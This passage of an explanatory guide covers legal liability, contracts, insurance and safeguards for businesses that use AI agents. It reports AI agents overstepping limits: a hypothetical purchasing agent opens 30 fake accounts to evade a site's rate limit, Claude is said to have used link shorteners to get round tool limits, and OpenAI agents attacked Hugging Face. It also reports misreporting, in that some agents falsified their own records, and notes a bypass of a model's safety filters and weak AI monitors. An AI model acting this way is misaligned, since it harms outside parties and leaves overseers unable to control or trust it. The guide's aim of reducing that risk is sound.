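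The site's owner could also allege that the business was negligent, for example by giving its agent too much freedom. Courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which would rule out many of these claims. Since 1 January 2026, however, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

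### Who bears the loss under the contracts?

Under the standard contracts, the customer bears most of the loss. The table's Anthropic column combines the three documents already described, and its OpenAI column combines the company's May 2025 agreement with its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an agent's actions? | The customer, for all activity under its account | The customer, which must also supervise the agent |
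| Which outside claims does the developer cover? | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Which outside claims must the customer cover? | Claims about its inputs, or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims about its content, its own applications, or use that breaks the agreement |
| What is the most a customer can usually recover for other losses? | The fees it paid in the previous 12 months | The same, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct |
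| What if the feature is a beta (an early trial version)? | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | Nothing |

The intellectual property promise protects a customer against, for example, a publisher's claim that Claude's output copied its book, but not against a claim by a company whose server the customer's agent has broken into.

Neither company's liability cap applies to the duty to cover third-party claims, so a customer whose agent breaks Anthropic's rules could owe Anthropic an unlimited amount, while Anthropic's liability for most of the customer's own losses is capped at a year's fees. Both companies also generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

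OpenAI's Service terms cover "dots", its name for one kind of agent, and related features. Under these terms, the customer decides what access and instructions to give the agent, must review its actions and communications, and is responsible for any purchases it makes. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, says OpenAI added these duties in an update on 30 September.

A newer version of OpenAI's Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from it, and its summary says the cap is still 12 months' fees, but other clauses may have changed. Large customers can also negotiate their own terms, so a business needs to read the contract it signed.

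### What insurers will cover

Insurance may not fill these gaps, because insurers have spent much of 2026 trying to avoid AI risks. In January, Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. By August, insurers appeared to be preparing to use such exclusions more widely (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work, and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

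Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder, so it may not cover a business whose own agent breaks into a supplier's system. Even when the business is the victim, it may be unclear whether an AI agent counts as an attacker. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers were still working out whether autonomous systems fit their usual definitions and who is liable for the losses these systems cause.

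Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the wording of the new exclusions, and these will probably lead to lawsuits. Many courts have read "arising out of" to require only a loose connection, so the exclusions could apply to a claim in which AI played a minor part. But courts also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

Specialist AI insurance exists, but most companies haven't bought it, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence about AI risks to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally also said that standard cyber controls hadn't helped in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in that figure, but it suggests that a business shouldn't assume its existing security will satisfy an insurer.

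Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. It had raised $10 million by October, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That is little compared with the claims several large customers could make after one faulty model update.

### The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

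Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted organisations. Three days later, the government effectively forced the company to withdraw both.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration that the company's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safety filters. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), the White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and demanded that it disable the models within about 90 minutes. The formal order, an export control, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, even inside the United States.

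Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of every user, so it turned off both models for all customers. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that competing models could do the same things. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's findings thought the government had overreacted.

The damage was probably limited, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. A business that had kept its old setup could go back to it. The withdrawal had also ended for at least one organization by late July, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5.

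A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do much more harm. Those businesses would also be unlikely to get compensation from Anthropic, whose terms exclude liability for suspending a service when the law prohibits it. Even without a government order, Anthropic can suspend a customer's access for breaking the rules, or end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

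An FTC order would probably not cut customers off as quickly as the June order, which the Commerce Department issued under national security powers. But both episodes give businesses a reason to plan for losing access to one developer's models.

Buying Claude through both Amazon's and Google's cloud services wouldn't solve the problem, because both depend on Anthropic's models. Switching between Anthropic and OpenAI would help if only one company were in trouble, but the FTC is investigating both. For an essential task, the safest backup may be an open-weight model that the business runs on its own computers, since no supplier can turn it off remotely. That model may perform worse, and the business would have to maintain the safeguards itself.

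### Example: a retailer's purchasing agent

Suppose a retailer builds a purchasing agent on Claude and gives it a login for a supplier's trade website. The site limits each account to 100 price checks an hour, and its terms forbid evading the limit. One evening, the retailer tells the agent to find the cheapest way to order 5,000 items by midnight. When the agent reaches the limit, it opens 30 new accounts under invented company names and sends thousands of requests.

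The site crashes and stays down for six hours. The supplier spends $40,000 on investigation and repairs, and loses $150,000 in profit on orders it can't take. These figures are invented, but the behaviour is plausible because Claude has used link shorteners to get past limits in its own tools.

The supplier could bring three main claims:

| Claim | What the supplier needs | What would help the retailer |
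|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The terms the retailer accepted, and server logs connecting it to the new accounts | Evidence that something else crashed the site |
| Unauthorised computer access | Evidence that the limit was a real barrier, that the retailer meant to get past it, and that the loss reached $5,000 | Instructions telling the agent to obey the site's limits |
| Negligence | Evidence that the retailer ignored an obvious risk | Tests, approval rules and a record of staff responding to alerts |

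The contract claim is the easiest because the supplier doesn't have to prove what anyone intended. The computer access claim depends heavily on what the retailer's staff wrote and knew. An instruction to get the order through "whatever it takes" would count against the retailer, as would an earlier warning from the supplier that nobody had passed on. The supplier's repair costs alone would exceed the $5,000 threshold. The negligence claim might fail if the court saw the loss as purely financial.

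Suppose the retailer settles for the full $190,000, having paid Anthropic $60,000 in fees over the past year. Even if it proved to an arbitrator that Anthropic was at fault, it could recover at most $60,000 and would bear the other $130,000. If the agent had used a beta feature, the retailer could recover at most $1,000 and would bear $189,000. It could easily recover nothing, because Anthropic provides its services "as is" and could argue that the settlement was mostly for lost profits, which its contract excludes.

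The supplier might also sue Anthropic. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids customers from bypassing other platforms' limits or terms, and it makes them responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. Anthropic could therefore tell the retailer to pay Anthropic's legal defence costs and any judgment against Anthropic, with no cap on the amount.

The retailer's one good reply would be that it doesn't have to cover a claim to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement. The FTC investigation could help the retailer make that case if it produced public evidence that Anthropic had misled customers about how readily Claude gets round limits. A consent order without an admission of wrongdoing would help less, and the FTC's private files wouldn't help unless they became public.

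Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the retailer could recover more than the cap by proving gross negligence. But the retailer would have to cover claims about its own applications, perhaps even if the agent hadn't broken any of OpenAI's rules.

### Reducing the risk

The most useful precaution is to limit what the agent can reach. *Start with Security*, the FTC's 2015 guide for businesses, advises restricting access to sensitive data and limiting administrative privileges. For an agent, that means its own account, a short list of permitted websites, a spending limit and no access to passwords it doesn't need. PocketOS might have kept its database if the token its agent found hadn't allowed deletions.

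Many security experts recommend treating agents like employees who might go rogue, according to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn prefers access controls and live network monitoring to relying on another AI to read an agent's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, found that AI summaries of the agents' messages often missed important details or were wrong.

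A person should also approve actions that affect outsiders. The Singapore government's January 2026 framework for AI agents recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps. Opening an account, accepting terms, submitting a form and making an unusually large purchase would all qualify. If the retailer had required approval for new accounts, its agent would have had to stop at the first one. Requiring approval for every web page would be counterproductive, because people soon stop reading the requests.

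Good logs would help a business answer an FTC demand, defend a lawsuit or make an insurance claim. They should record the agent's instructions, actions and approvals, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, and Kahn notes that OpenAI hadn't preserved about 10% of the logs from the Hugging Face incident. But an opponent can also demand the logs, so a business should decide how long to keep them and stop deleting them as soon as a dispute seems likely.

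To protect its data, a business should send the agent only what it needs and check whether any no-storage agreement it has covers the model it uses. It should also make sure that someone monitors the email address it gave the AI company. Anthropic can send legal notices there, and a warning that the FTC wants a customer's records could go unread if the address belongs to a former employee.

Before advertising a consumer product, the business should test each claim about the agent's limits and keep the results. It should also ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers damage the agent does to someone else's system. If not, the business can negotiate a higher liability cap with the AI company, buy specialist cover, or keep the agent away from sites where a mistake would be expensive.

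The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for contingency plans in case a high-risk AI system from an outside supplier fails. A contract with a second supplier isn't enough, because another model may follow the same instructions incorrectly or use its permissions differently. The business also needs to run its real tasks on the backup from time to time, with the same limits and approvals, and know which tasks its staff could do by hand until the switch is complete.
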